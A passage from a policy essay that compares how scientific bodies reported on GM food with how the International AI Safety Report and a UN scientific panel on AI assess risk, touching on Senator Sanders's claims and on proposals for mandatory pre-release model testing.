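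Sanders cited the same local votes on 2 December, when he told the Senate that AI is a national emergency. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* quotes him: "I am not an expert. But I do listen to the experts." Defenders of GM food used to say much the same to its critics, but Sanders was less inclined to defer to experts in that dispute. In 2013 he proposed letting states require labels on GM food, arguing that people have a right to know what they eat. The Senate rejected it by 71 votes to 27.

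Sanders's two positions are compatible, because a right to know what one eats doesn't depend on whether the food is dangerous. But his case on AI depends heavily on what experts think, and he overstated how much they agree. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) quotes him as saying that "most scientists believe" AI could surpass humans in the very near future. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave only an even chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2042. Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill in the new Congress.

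### Who speaks for science

Politicians can quote whichever experts they like unless an institution has the standing to report what scientists as a whole think. The National Academies and EFSA had that role for GM food. The nearest equivalents for AI are the International AI Safety Report and the UN's panel.

| Body | Who chose its members | What it examines | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
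| National Academies committee (2016) | The Academies, a private institution that advises the US government | GM crops already on the market | The food is no riskier than its conventional counterparts |
| EFSA | The EU agency itself | One GM product at a time, largely from the developer's data | A separate opinion on each product |
| International AI Safety Report (2026) | Its chair and his team, with advisers nominated by governments | General-purpose AI | Present systems lack the abilities needed to escape control; experts disagree about the future |
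| UN panel (2026) | The UN General Assembly | All non-military AI | Safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities |

The UN panel has the strongest claim to speak for people outside the United States and China. Its 40 members come from 37 countries, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, voted against. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's task as documenting scientific consensus and disagreement without prescribing policy, which is roughly the division of labour that Collins and Evans recommend. The panel's independence is less secure than this suggests, because Bengio, one of its two chairs, also signed the call for a ban on superintelligence. He is entitled to his opinion, but governments that dislike the panel's findings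 will point to his signature. According to the United Nations, the panel is not allowed to examine military AI, so its reports will omit one way AI could cause a disaster.

Both AI reports resemble the academies' GM reports in purpose and form, but their conclusions about catastrophe can't rest on the same kind of evidence, because researchers could test GM maize but can't test a superintelligence that nobody has built. The panel can establish how present systems behave and how well safeguards work on them, as it did in its conclusion about safeguards. It can't issue a finding on extinction with anything like the authority of the finding on GM food.

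EFSA's work would be easier to copy. Regulators could require developers to submit each powerful model for assessment before release, as they do with each GM crop. Government institutes in Britain and the United States already test some models, but they rely on the developers' cooperation. Amodei and Cantwell both want tests that companies can't refuse, and Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, wants an independent agency with powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration. As with GM soybeans, regulators would learn little about one model by testing another.

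The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. A committee on AI catastrophe may not get twenty years of evidence to study, as the academies' committee did with GM harvests. The panel's rules make early warnings even harder because, as Ressa told reporters, it requires a broad scientific consensus before including a finding. That protects it from the charge of alarmism, but it could also keep out a danger that a third of its members take seriously, which a cautious government would want to know about. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested that an advisory council approve the reports by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus. That would have let the panel say more, but it would also have meant publishing findings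 that some of its own experts reject.
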